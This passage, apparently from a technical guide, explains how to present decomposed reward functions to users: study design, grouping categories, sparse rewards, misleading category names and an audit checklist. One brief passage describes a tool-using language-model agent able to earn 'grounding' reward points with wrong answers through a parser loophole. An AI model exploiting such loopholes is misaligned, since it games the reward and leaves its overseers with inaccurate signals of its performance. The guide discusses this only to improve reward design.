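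4. **Separate learning from testing.** Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 practice questions with feedback and then 20 without. The robot's test questions should use new situations, including some in which an obvious rule such as "it takes the shortest route" fails. A second robot that protects the floor instead of people would be a good addition, because the two differ only when the lobby is crowded. If managers will have the bars at work, they should have them in the test as well, as long as the bars don't give away the answer.

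5. **Change one thing at a time.** Four groups would see the same moments as videos: one without bars, one with bars for the chosen action, one with bars for both actions, and one with both sets of bars and the alternative future. Comparing neighbouring groups then shows what each addition contributes.

6. **Use more than one kind of test.** A ranking shows whether people know the weights, and a prediction or demonstration shows whether they can work out the consequences. The list of priorities should include a few that play no part in the robot's reward, such as noise, to catch people who would agree to anything. An open question at the end may bring up something like the fear of harming allies.

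7. **Record confidence with every answer.** The useful figure is how often people are right when they say they are sure. Satisfaction can help to choose between two explanations that work equally well, and it predicts whether anyone will bother to use them.

8. **Recruit enough people and publish the plan beforehand.** Individual scores vary widely. In Baer and colleagues' fully correct group the standard deviation was 0.24, and by a common rule of thumb (16 × variance ÷ difference²) a study with that much variation needs about 90 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably. Amitai and colleagues had about 30 per group, enough for a gap as large as the one between 0.64 and 0.45 but too few to settle whether bars alone are better than COViz.

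## Deciding how many categories to show

The delivery robot's three categories fit easily on a chart, but ArmoRM scores answers on 19 objectives, and one of Lin and colleagues' agents predicted 131 features. A designer working with a reward with many categories can show all of them, show only some, or group several under one label (an abstraction).

Suppose the robot's reward has grown to eight categories. At the depot, the lobby differs from the corridor as follows:

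| Category | Difference | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +3.4 | Service | +4.2 |
| Lateness | +0.8 | | |
| Moves | +1.5 | Energy | +1.8 |
| Turns | +0.3 | | |
| Bumps | −2.7 | People | −3.9 |
| Near misses | −0.9 | | |
| Noise | −0.3 | | |
| Floor marks | −0.1 | Building | −0.1 |
| Total | +2.0 | Total | +2.0 |

The four groups add up to the robot's actual margin of 2, while the two largest single bars, delivery and bumps, add up to only 0.7. A minimal sufficient explanation would select its subset more carefully, but it selects a new one in every state. A manager who reads one explanation a day may therefore see all eight categories within a week, whereas the groups stay the same.

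Category values can be added together because they are all in units of reward, but the weights behind them can't be combined this way. If the penalty is 10 for a bump and 1 for a move, averaging them into "5.5 for wear and tear" is meaningless unless users know how many bumps and moves a normal trip contains.

### Full lists and hand-made groups

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of reward explanations while varying the number of features in the reward. When there were more features, people had a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Giving people the reward information directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information also came with a higher workload.

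Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. In the complex settings, participants also had a lower workload with abstractions and rated them better. These results favour grouping for someone who has to read the explanation while doing something else, but give little reason to simplify for a developer who has hours to study the reward function.

In her thesis experiments, Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents shared the work. The results again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload, and showed that an abstraction has to suit the domain, the context and the user. Participants rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few.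 If that is right, it might be better for a building to use one robot for parcels and another for waste than a single robot whose reward covers both.

The groupings in the 2022 experiment were made by hand, so the result depends partly on their quality. The experiment also doesn't show how coarse a grouping can be before it stops being useful.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a method for making groupings automatically. It looks for labels that reveal as much as possible about one quantity while recording as little as possible about another. Sanneman and colleagues apply it to rewards, with X for the features of a state, Y for its reward and Z for the label that the user sees:

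maximise I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. I(X; Z) is the complexity of the explanation, and I(Y; Z) is its informativeness. The designer sets β, the penalty for each bit of complexity.

Four places in the robot's building are enough to work through an example. The corridor and the lobby are on the ground floor, the archive and the café on the first. Driving through the corridor or the archive gives −1, and driving through the lobby or the café gives −9. All four places are equally likely, so naming one takes 2 bits, while naming its reward takes 1. With β at 0.5, the groupings score as follows:

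- Four labels, one per place: 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0
- Two labels by reward (corridor and archive, café and lobby): 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Two labels by floor: 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5
- One label for everything: 0 − 0 = 0

Grouping by reward is the best choice for any β between 0 and 1. Grouping by floor is just as complex, but it gives no information about the reward, because each floor has one cheap place and one expensive one.

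Rewards seldom repeat as they do in this example. If the archive gives −2 and the café −8, all four rewards differ, and each reward identifies its place. Every grouping then provides as many bits about the reward as about the place, so grouping by floor gets the same score from the formula as grouping by reward. The number of bits depends on whether rewards differ, but not on how much. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judge their groupings by reward distortion, the mean squared error of someone who knows only the label and guesses the average reward for that label, which is the best possible guess.

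| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Rewards shown | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0 | −5 | 12.5 |
| By floor | 1 | −5, −5 | 12.5 |
| By reward | 1 | −1.5, −8.5 | 0.25 |
| Corridor, archive, the other two together | 1.5 | −1, −2, −8.5 | 0.125 |
| One label per place | 2 | −1, −2, −8, −9 | 0 |

One well-chosen bit removes 98% of the error, and the second bit removes the rest. If the designer minimizes the error plus a penalty for each bit, two labels based on reward are the best choice for any penalty between 0.25 and 12.25, so the exact penalty hardly matters in this case.

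Four places can be grouped in only 15 ways, so a person can check every grouping by hand. A grid of 25 squares can be grouped in more than four quintillion ways, so Sanneman and colleagues use a solver. They warn that exact methods may become too slow for larger problems and suggest approximate ones. If the number of labels is fixed in advance, a program can sort the places by reward and then only has to choose where to cut the list, because the groups that give the smallest squared error always consist of neighbours in that list.

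Groups made this way don't come with names. "Corridor and archive" might be called "quiet areas", but a longer list could group the corridor, the roof and the director's office, which have no obvious name in common. A heat map can show such a group in a single colour, but someone has to find a fitting name for a chart that uses words.

A small error for single places also does not guarantee that the user will predict the right route, because the errors can add up along the way. Suppose one route takes five moves through the corridor and another takes four through the archive. Their real totals, without discounting, are −5 and −8, so the robot takes the corridor. A user who knows only that both places give −1.5 per move calculates −7.5 for the corridor and −6 for the archive, and expects the robot to take the archive.

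### What people understood from the groupings

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether error predicts understanding and whether complexity predicts workload. In one task, people planned a route across a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. One version had random rewards. In the regular version, a single square was worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with every step away from it. In the other task, people collected coloured samples whose reward depended on how much blue the colour contained. The reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue in one version and varied irregularly in the other.

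The explanation was always a heat map with one to eight regions. Among good groupings, the more complex ones have smaller errors, which would make the effects of complexity and error hard to separate. The researchers therefore also made groupings based on the wrong quantity, such as a square's column or the amount of red in a colour. These could have many regions and still contain little information about the reward.

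Each participant saw one map for each version of a task. After each map they ranked squares or colours by importance (feature ranking), drew the best route they could (best demonstration), and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard six-question survey of how demanding a task was. The analysis covered 45 people for each task. The table gives rank correlations, which are −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises.

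| Version | Error and feature ranking | Error and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Regular grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, jumping | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity in both tasks. On the grids, each extra bit added about 34 points to a base of 80. A map with eight equally large regions, which takes 3 bits, is therefore an estimated two times as much work as a map with one region, or slightly more. This estimate assumes that workload rises linearly with complexity, but Sanneman and colleagues suspect that explanations might become harder to interpret when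 they are very simple.

The correlation of −0.97 partly reflects the maps rather than how well people read them, because nobody can rank 25 squares that are all shown in one colour. The ranking scores were also low throughout. The fitted score for a map without any error is 0.35 out of 1, and by the published formula, someone who put the squares of the random grid in an arbitrary order would score about a third. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing maps than to measuring how much anyone understood.

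The best demonstration task gives stronger evidence, because people had to use the map to plan. On the grids, the fitted score fell from about 1 for a map without error to just under 0.5 for a map with an error of 0.25, near the top of the range of errors.

In the colour task, error did not predict how well people acted. Some participants found the best route by luck even when their map was useless, which obscures any relationship. Sanneman and colleagues also point to the layout. The heat map on the grids covered the same squares as the route, but in the colour task people had to find each sample's colour in a separate chart, read off its reward and apply it to the route. The fitted workload for a map with a single region was 156 in the colour task, compared with 80 on the grids. That difference is larger than the effect of two extra bits. The tasks and the people also differed, so the layout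 can't explain all of it, but a designer who has cut a chart from eight bars to four may gain as much again by moving it next to the thing it describes.

Error predicted the rankings better for the regular grid and the smooth colour reward than for the irregular versions. Sanneman and colleagues take this as some evidence that rewards that change gradually are easier to group. The robot's reward for bumping into people changes abruptly, since a near miss and a bump are a few centimetres apart but their rewards may differ by 10.

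All of this requires the true reward function. For a reward model with no named parts, a designer could group answers by score, but the method would not explain what the answers in a group have in common.

### Designing a reward that is short to begin with

The approaches so far shorten the explanation and leave the reward unchanged. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) shortens the reward itself. But an agent can learn slowly from a short reward, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent may wander for a long time before finding it. Shaping hints of the safe form speed up learning, but they attach a number to almost every state and action.

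Devidze and colleagues let the designer limit how many states, besides the goal, can give the agent a reward. A program then searches within this limit for the reward function that lets the agent learn fastest. Any policy that is best under the new reward function must also be best under the original one.

To estimate how fast a reward teaches, the program measures how soon it favours the right action. The lead of the right action over a wrong action a in state s, counting only rewards up to h steps ahead, is

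lead_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, right action) − Q_h(s, a)

The program compares this with the full lead, which counts all future reward under the original reward function:

informativeness = −(sum over s, a and h of max(0, full lead − lead_h))

Suppose the delivery robot is four moves from the recipient and gets 20 for a delivery and nothing else. Driving on is worth 0.729 × 20 = 14.58. Turning back wastes two moves and is worth 0.59 × 20 = 11.81, so the full lead is 2.77. Neither option earns anything over the next two moves, so the lead over those moves is zero, and the shortfall of 2.77 counts against the reward. A reward at a doorway along the route would reduce the shortfall.

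The program adds states one at a time until it fills its budget. At each step, it tries every remaining state, works out the best reward values for each, and keeps the state that raises informativeness most. The highest possible score is zero, which a full set of safe hints based on the optimal values reaches. A sparser reward can at best match that score, and for many tasks it scores lower. The gap is only an estimate of how much longer the agent will need with the sparser reward.

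In practice, a small budget can work nearly as well as a larger one. One test used a building with four rooms and 49 squares, where the original reward was 10 for a single action in the goal square. When people added rewards by hand in five more squares, the agent learned an inferior policy. This problem disappeared when the program chose the values for the same five squares. When it also chose the squares, three were enough for a comparable result. In the other test, an agent had to fetch a key at one end of a line and carry it to the other. It learned nothing from the original reward, but both the full set of hints and a reward with a budget of five improved learning substantially. The shorter reward gave a large bonus for picking up the key, which anyone who knows the task would understand.

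The method requires an expert who already knows the best policy, or at least a good approximation, and measures of learning speed don't reflect this requirement. This suits a teacher who sets exercises for a learner, as in the educational games Devidze and colleagues mention, where the learners are people. It is less useful to a designer who is training an agent to find a solution nobody knows.

The evidence on readability is also indirect, because Devidze and colleagues use sparseness as a proxy for it and tested only simulated agents. Even a reward limited to five squares can contain 20 different numbers, one for each of four actions in each square. A bonus for the key is a hint about how to reach the goal, so a chart that lists it next to the goal should label it as a hint. Otherwise a user may conclude that the designer wants the agent to collect keys.

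A follow-up paper, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024), adapts the reward to what the agent can already do, while limiting it to a few states or a tree structure. Each version may be short enough to read, but the reward keeps changing during training, so a user who sees one version doesn't know what the agent learned from the others.

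### A procedure for choosing the level of detail

A designer can find the right number of categories for a particular user and task in six steps. None of the experiments described here established a number that is right for everyone.

1. Write down what the user has to decide, and what else they are doing at the time. A developer looking for a fault should get every category, since any group might conceal it. A building manager at a desk can probably cope with the robot's eight bars too. Someone who watches six robots while answering the telephone needs groups.

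2. Ask a few users to sort the categories into groups and name them. Then have a program find the grouping with the smallest error for the same number of labels. If the users' version is nearly as accurate, use theirs, because it comes with names they understand. If it is much worse, find the category that causes most of the error and give it a label of its own.

3. Check the groups against the robot's choices. Take recorded situations, work out from the labels alone which route looks better, and count how often the robot did something else. Include rare situations on purpose, because mistakes there hardly affect an average over all trips. Also look inside any group that combines gains with losses, since these can cancel out.

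4. Put the explanation where the user makes the decision. For the manager, this means colouring the routes on the floor plan instead of printing a separate chart.

5. Test three levels of detail, such as three, five and eight categories, on the same situations. Record both the users' decisions and their workload. Choose the smallest number of categories at which decisions are about as good as with the full list. If five categories and eight lead to equally good decisions but five take less effort, the other three belong one click away.

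6. Let users open a group to see what it contains, and let them change the default. Sanneman and colleagues warn that engineers may opt for detailed explanations which the people who have to read them find too demanding. An operator may also want four bars during a shift and all eight after an accident.

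## When the designer's categories mislead

Users who open a group can see the categories inside it, but the designer chose those too. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe reward decomposition as splitting the reward into "semantically meaningful" types. Infinitely many splits give the same reward, so the types can sum to the total reward without meaning anything to a user.

### One reward, many charts

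Suppose a reward consists of two categories, r₁ and r₂, and g is any function of the state and the action. Moving g from the second category to the first changes nothing the agent receives:

r₁ + r₂ = (r₁ + g) + (r₂ − g)

Moving a reward term g from category 2 to category 1 leaves the total reward and the best policy unchanged, but it can change the bars that explain the agent's preferences. If G(s, a) is the Q-value that g would have on its own under that policy, the category values become Q₁ + G and Q₂ − G. When a user compares two actions, the difference in category 1 rises by G(s, a₁) − G(s, a₂), and the difference in category 2 falls by the same amount. These differences stay the same only if G is equal for both actions, as it is for potential-based shaping rewards.

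The delivery robot shows how easily this happens. Its designer loses 10 for every bump, and suppose that 6 of these stand for repairs to the robot and 4 for the annoyance to the person. The repairs could go under "people", since a person was involved, or under "upkeep", together with the battery. These are the differences between the lobby and the corridor:

| Where the repairs go | Delivery | Upkeep | People | Total |
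|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +3.42 | +1.54 | −2.70 | +2.26 |
| Upkeep | +3.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 | +2.26 |

In the first chart, the lobby route involves less upkeep for the robot. In the second, it involves slightly more, and the burden on people is less than half as large as in the first. Both charts are correct, and nothing the robot does could show which is better.

Other ways of splitting the reward are just as valid but useless. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mentions one that puts half of every reward in each of two categories and another that puts the whole reward in the first category and nothing in the second.

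### How merging two categories hides a trade-off

A van prefers action 1 to action 2, with a difference of +8 for travel time, +1 for courtesy and −8 for cargo damage. To shorten the chart, the designer merges travel time and cargo damage into "delivery quality". The user sees 0 for delivery quality and +1 for courtesy, and concludes that the van acts out of courtesy.

The user is partly right, since the two actions would tie without courtesy. But the chart doesn't show that the van will accept a good deal of damage to save time. If a later deadline halves the value of travel time, the total becomes 4 + 1 − 8 = −3 and the van switches to action 2. Courtesy hasn't changed, so the user can't make sense of the switch.

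A minimal sufficient explanation makes this worse. After the merger no disadvantages remain, so a program that follows the earlier advice would print "better or equal in every category". Even the full list causes trouble, because it produces one of the ties on which the published procedure fails. A program that then printed only the advantages would leave out the damage.

A designer can measure how much a group conceals in a given decision:

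hidden amount = (sum of |Δ_c| over the group) − |sum of Δ_c over the group|

Here it is 16 − 0 = 16, compared with a total difference of 1. Calculating this for a few thousand recorded decisions shows which groups regularly combine large gains with large losses. The designer can then split those groups, or display "delivery quality: +8 and −8" instead of 0.

### "But the agent learned from these categories"

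Designers have a reasonable defence of their categories. Septon and colleagues point out that reward decomposition becomes part of the agent's decision model during training, whereas saliency maps are produced afterwards and may not be faithful to it. On this view, the categories reflect how the agent decides, because it chooses an action by adding up their values.

The strength of this defence depends on the learning rule. A tabular drQ agent makes the same choices however the designer splits the same reward, so the categories affect only the report. Under HRA's rule, the split also affects behaviour. At the junction with three exits, the HRA agent waits forever because it values categories A and B separately. If the designer merges them into one category, the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning and the agent leaves by the compromise exit. The defence is therefore strongest for HRA, whose category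 values are the worst forecasts of what the agent will receive.

The defence also doesn't justify the categories' names, because a designer who renames "courtesy" to "category 2" and retrains with the same random numbers gets the same agent.

It fails completely when someone draws the categories after training. Kim and colleagues have a language model do this for their water tanks. The reward there is

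reward = −(100 × level error₁² + 100 × level error₂² + change in pump voltages²)

and the agent learned only from the total. The language model could return three categories, or put both level errors under "tracking". The second choice would be tidy, and it would hide the competition between the two tanks, which was the researchers' reason for choosing this system.

Increasingly, there is no human designer to ask what a category was for. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes language models that write reward functions, propose new components and revise them after each round of training. The resulting code is readable, but its labels can still be misleading.

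The defence still has some value, because if the category values are accurate, the bars show rewards the agent was actually trained on. But the categories' names and boundaries can still fail to suit the user in several ways.

### Considerations with no bar

Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function for driving that rewards progress but leaves out the passengers' experience. The car may brake and accelerate violently, and even a complete, accurate chart of its reward would show no problem. Users usually notice this kind of omission when the agent does something they dislike and no bar on the chart drops.

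The designer can't find missing outcomes by reading the reward code, so they need a list of outcomes from somewhere else. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. They also name people whose interests count, such as cyclists, residents and regulators. The designer can go through such a list with some of these people and print next to the chart what the reward omits, such as "Noise: not part of the reward". A bar of zero would wrongly suggest that both routes are equally quiet.

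Buying or downloading a model with named parts doesn't remove the problem. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes that ArmoRM's interpretability is limited to its predefined objectives.

### Names broader than the code

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for a language-model agent that uses tools. The reward adds points for correctness and "grounding" and subtracts points for cost, redundancy and actions. The training software gave the reward function only the agent's output text and the correct answer, so the code had to work out grounding, cost and redundancy by parsing the transcript. A chart bar labelled "grounding" would therefore show what the parser found in the text, which may differ from what the agent relied on. Most readers, though, would take the label to mean that the answer rests on the evidence the agent retrieved. The agent could also earn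 grounding points with a wrong answer, since each term counted independently of correctness. DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of such loopholes to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

"Safety" is a particularly tempting label for designers to use. For nine published driving rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, that rate was about 2,000 times what they would expect from a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard is unfair. A passenger who saw a bar labelled "safety" in a car trained on such a reward would expect much safer driving than the reward requires.

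To test a name, the designer looks for an event that fits the name but probably won't trigger the code, and another that triggers the code but doesn't fit the name. If the delivery robot detects bumps with a pressure sensor, it receives no penalty when a person leaps out of its way, but it may receive a penalty of 10 for brushing against a curtain. The designer can then improve the code or give the category a more accurate name, such as "bumper contacts".

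### Categories that overlap

A driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues, who use this example, warn that such overlap also makes it harder for designers to understand what their reward encourages. They suggest separating harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, and counting repairs only once.

Dividing one consideration too finely has the opposite effect. The shuttle's chart had a disadvantage of 5 for distance to pedestrians and an advantage of 3 for battery. If the designer splits distance to pedestrians into adults and children, at 2.5 each, battery becomes the tallest bar. A user who looks for the tallest bars will think the shuttle gives more weight to its battery than to pedestrians.

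Some categories measure different things but vary together in the recordings. The delivery robot's penalties for moves and for lateness both grow with the length of the route, so their bars rise and fall together and a user can't tell which one would matter if they diverged. The designer can find such pairs by calculating the correlation between the category differences over many decisions. If the correlation is close to 1 or −1, the designer can build a situation that separates the two categories, such as a short route with a slow lift, and show it to users. To check for double counting, the designer only needs to trigger one event in a simulator and see how many categories change.

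### Rewards written to help training

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving agents and found that 13 rewarded behaviour that is only a means to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated these hints from the true reward. On a chart, such a hint looks like a goal, as it did in Lunar Lander. A passenger might conclude that the car dislikes changing lanes and wonder whether it would change lanes to avoid a cyclist.

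Designers add hints even when they don't need them. In the study by Booth and colleagues, any of the available algorithms could learn the hunger task from a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger. Still, 97% of the 30 experts shaped the reward. They tried about four versions each. One expert, choosing the reward for being thirsty but not hungry, said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Someone who later read that value off a chart would mistake it for a considered judgement about thirst.

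The numbers in a reward can also depend on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easiest maps. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger over a DDQN training run and submitted one that achieved about 1,000.

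In a separate computer experiment, a reward of −1 for three of the agent's four conditions and 0.1 for the fourth produced at least four times as many hunger-free steps with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 as with one of 0.99. Across 5,196 rewards, the rankings at these two settings were almost unrelated. The size of a weight may therefore reflect what happened to work with one algorithm rather than how much anyone cares about the outcome. In the doctoral thesis *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) concludes that experts write rewards with the algorithm in mind instead of specifying the task independently.

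Testing on convenient cases hides such faults. The experts' rewards led to the intended behaviour 83% of the time when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. These findings all come from one small grid world, with one-hour sessions and mostly student participants. Practitioners seem to work in a similar way, though. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

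For each category, the designer can ask whether anyone would still want it if the agent learned instantly. If not, the category is a hint to help the agent learn, and it should have its own colour and label. Training without the hint may be too slow, but where it is practical, the designer should do it once and see which decisions change.

### Descriptions the agent doesn't use

A situation description can be wrong even when its measured accuracy is high. Suppose the robot's explanation is "I take the corridor when the lobby is crowded", but the robot has learned to go by the clock, because the lobby fills up between eight and ten. In a log of 1,000 trips, the crowd and the clock predict the same route on 960, and the robot takes that route every time. On the other 40, it follows the clock 38 times. The description is therefore right on 962 of the 1,000 trips, but it will fail on a public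 holiday, when the lobby is empty at nine and the robot still takes the corridor.

Only the 40 trips where the two disagree are informative, and the description is right on 5% of them. A designer should therefore list the other signals that usually accompany a concept and score the description on cases where the concept and those signals disagree. If the log has too few such cases, a simulator can generate them by filling the lobby at three in the afternoon and keeping everything else the same.

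### Words that users read differently

An operator of the water tanks can ask Kim and colleagues' system for "more conservative" behaviour. A language model turns the word into a smoothing factor α between 0 and 1, which makes the pumps change gradually:

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − last new voltage)

The system, running on GPT-4.1, chose the expected arguments for every test question. But the researchers assumed in those tests that "conservative" means slow changes. An operator might mean keeping the tanks well below the brim, and in an emergency that could require a very fast change. Likewise, a passenger who wants a car to drive conservatively probably still wants it to brake hard when a child is in front of it.

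Before showing users the chart, a designer can test the category names by playing users a dozen recorded moments and asking which ones count as "courtesy" or "a near miss". If users' answers differ from the code's labels, the threshold or the name needs changing. If users disagree with each other, no single name will be clear to all of them, and the chart should show the measurement instead, for example "came within 50 cm of a person".

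### Asking users for the categories

Users could choose the categories themselves, but *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) observes that people struggle to identify and describe every feature relevant to a task from scratch. It is easier to object to something the robot has just done. A robot can also help by naming the feature it is uncertain about, but in Merker and colleagues' studies it could only pick from a supplied list.

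*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that starts from such objections. Its feature list can be incomplete, contain irrelevant features, or describe features at the wrong level of generality, and FLEX has one edit for each fault. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance to the laptop, widens it to cover electronic devices in general, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

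In a simulated test that required all three edits, the behaviour FLEX produced scored 0.99 on a scale from the worst possible (0) to the best (1). A system that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list and removed features scored 0.83. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated robot arm rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding what they meant.

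These participants corrected the robot towards goals the researchers had given them, so the study doesn't show that people can express their own goals. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which fails for personal or unusual preferences. A user who keeps an old laptop as a coaster, for example, would have to correct the model's assumptions. Since the language model writes both the name of a new feature and the code that measures it, the name can again cover more than the code measures. A category collected from users belongs on the chart as a reason only after the agent has learned from it. If the agent has no reward for courtesy, a "courtesy" bar would at best show a forecast of something that played no part in the agent's choice.

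### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let users demonstrate a feature instead of describing it. Suppose a robot arm carries a mug over a laptop, and its reward has features for the angle of the mug and its height above the table but nothing for the laptop. The user pushes the arm away. Their method, FERL, then does the following:

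1. It estimates how well the existing features can explain the push. If this confidence falls below a threshold, it treats a feature as missing.
2. It asks for feature traces. The user puts the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and leads it away until the feature no longer applies.
3. It trains a small neural network to give values near 1 at the start of each trace, near 0 at the end, and falling in between.
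4. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push to adjust the weight.

A single trace yields many comparisons because every earlier point should have a higher value than every later one. In the experiments with expert teachers, traces averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length yields 741 comparisons.

The method learned most of the six test features well from ten expert traces, but it had trouble with one about passing between two objects. In three tasks with one missing feature, its learned rewards were closer to the true rewards than those from a neural network that learned everything from demonstrations, however much data the two methods received.

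Twelve users then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the users' features also beat the network trained on demonstrations, even though experts had given those demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts also gave the corrections that set the weights for the users' features. In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the user teaches every feature from scratch. This usually worked better than the alternative, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features.

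Features taught by users are appealing for explanations because the user already has a word for them. But all twelve users had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues concede that people may not know how to teach an abstract feature like comfort. The network may also learn something other than what the user meant. Training on positions and orientations together worked poorly because the two were correlated in the data, so the published results use one or the other. A designer should test a taught feature in a new setting, as the researchers did by moving the laptop, before putting the user's name for it on a chart.

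### Learning the split from data

If neither designers nor users can be trusted to choose the categories, a program might be able to find them, but it needs a rule for preferring one way of dividing the reward to another. Grimm and Singh, in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019), look for categories whose rewards an agent can collect separately, and rule out categories with no reward. This suits games with different things to pick up, but is less suited to the delivery robot because it uses battery whatever else it pursues.

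Lin, Yang and colleagues use a different rule in RD2. Each category should depend on as few state features as possible, and on some information that the others don't use. A network predicts each category's reward from the features selected for that category, and training penalizes errors in the total reward, large selections and overlap between selections.

The test used a small world where finding a treasure earns 2 and running into a monster loses 2. The program received only the total reward, yet it separated the two sources almost perfectly. When both happened at once, for a total of 0, it predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster.

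Atari games were harder. In Gopher, the agent earned 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. In one example, the program split the 0.8 into 0.21 for filling a hole and 0.61 for catching a gopher. That split may be good enough for learning, and RD2 agents did learn faster than the alternatives, but a user would see a bar for filling holes when no hole was filled.

The categories also have no names or fixed order. For the driving game Up'n Down, Lin, Yang and colleagues say the first category represents jumping on cars when they report its values, but flags when they report its saliency maps. Different training runs may explain this, since swapping two categories gives an equally good split. Either way, someone has to look at examples and name the categories again after each run.

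The designer also chooses the number of categories. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, compared two categories with three. Using three worked better in some games and made little difference or did slightly worse in others. The paper compared scores, so its results don't show which number a person would understand better.

RD2's rule also can't make some distinctions that people care about. For example, harm to a person and damage to the robot depend on the same collision and therefore on the same features, so RD2 can't give each its own category.

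Newer work on reward models for language models proves when such factors can be found. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors the reward depends on from spurious ones, and shows that under certain conditions the relevant part is identifiable "up to an invertible transformation". If that part consists of correctness and politeness, a program that learned their sum and their difference instead would also satisfy the theorem, because these contain the same information, but they would be unsuitable for a chart. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) has a similar result for factors shared by several tasks, which it recovers as a group. Both results help to exclude irrelevant influences, but neither determines how to divide up the relevant ones.

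A method can keep the designer's named features and learn only their weights. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits weights to given features of the state in a taxi game, where having the passenger on board emerged as an important subgoal. The designer still has to supply the features, and the weights describe how valuable a situation is, which is different from what earns reward.

### Showing what the bars leave out

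A cheaper remedy is to add one more bar for everything the others don't account for:

remainder(s, a) = total value of a in s − sum of the category values shown

Adding up the three bars in Septon and colleagues' highway chart can't reveal the missing crash penalty, because the sum includes only the rewards the bars show. To check for missing categories, the designer has to run the agent in a simulator, record the complete reward and subtract the bars' total from it. The remainder will include prediction errors as well as missing categories, so a large remainder is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself identify the cause.

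The remainder is zero whenever the categories add up to the full difference, as 0 and +1 do in the van's merged chart. It stays zero even if the reward omits something people care about, such as noise. To find that kind of gap, a designer has to compare the agent with people. FERL's confidence estimate does this, although either a missing feature or a clumsy push can lower it. An office could do something similar without a robot arm. It could record each time the building manager overrides the robot and check whether any weights on the existing categories would have led to the manager's choice. If none would, a category is probably missing.

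### An audit checklist

A designer working alone can do the first four checks with the reward code and a simulator. The next three need a log of decisions, and the last three need other people.

1. Link every bar to the lines of code that produce it, and rename any bar whose name covers more than those lines measure.
2. Trigger each event once and note which categories respond. An event that moves two bars needs a reason to do so.
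3. Mark every hint, and write down why each weight has its value. "It trained better" is an honest answer, but users should know it.
4. Record the full reward in simulation, subtract the bars, and explain any large remainder.
5. Calculate the hidden amount for every group and the correlation between every pair of categories, including in rare situations.
6. Write a second split that a sensible colleague might have chosen, and produce both explanations for 100 decisions. Where they would lead a reader to different conclusions, show the finer categories.
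7. Score each situation description on the cases where it disagrees with the signals that usually accompany it.
8. Ask people affected by the agent which outcomes matter to them, and list the ones that the reward omits.
9. Have users sort recorded moments under the category names before they see how the code sorts them.
10. Give the finished chart to someone who hasn't seen the reward, together with the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely reported all of these along with its reward. Ask this person what the agent would give up for what, and test the answers in the simulator. Repeat the audit whenever the reward changes.
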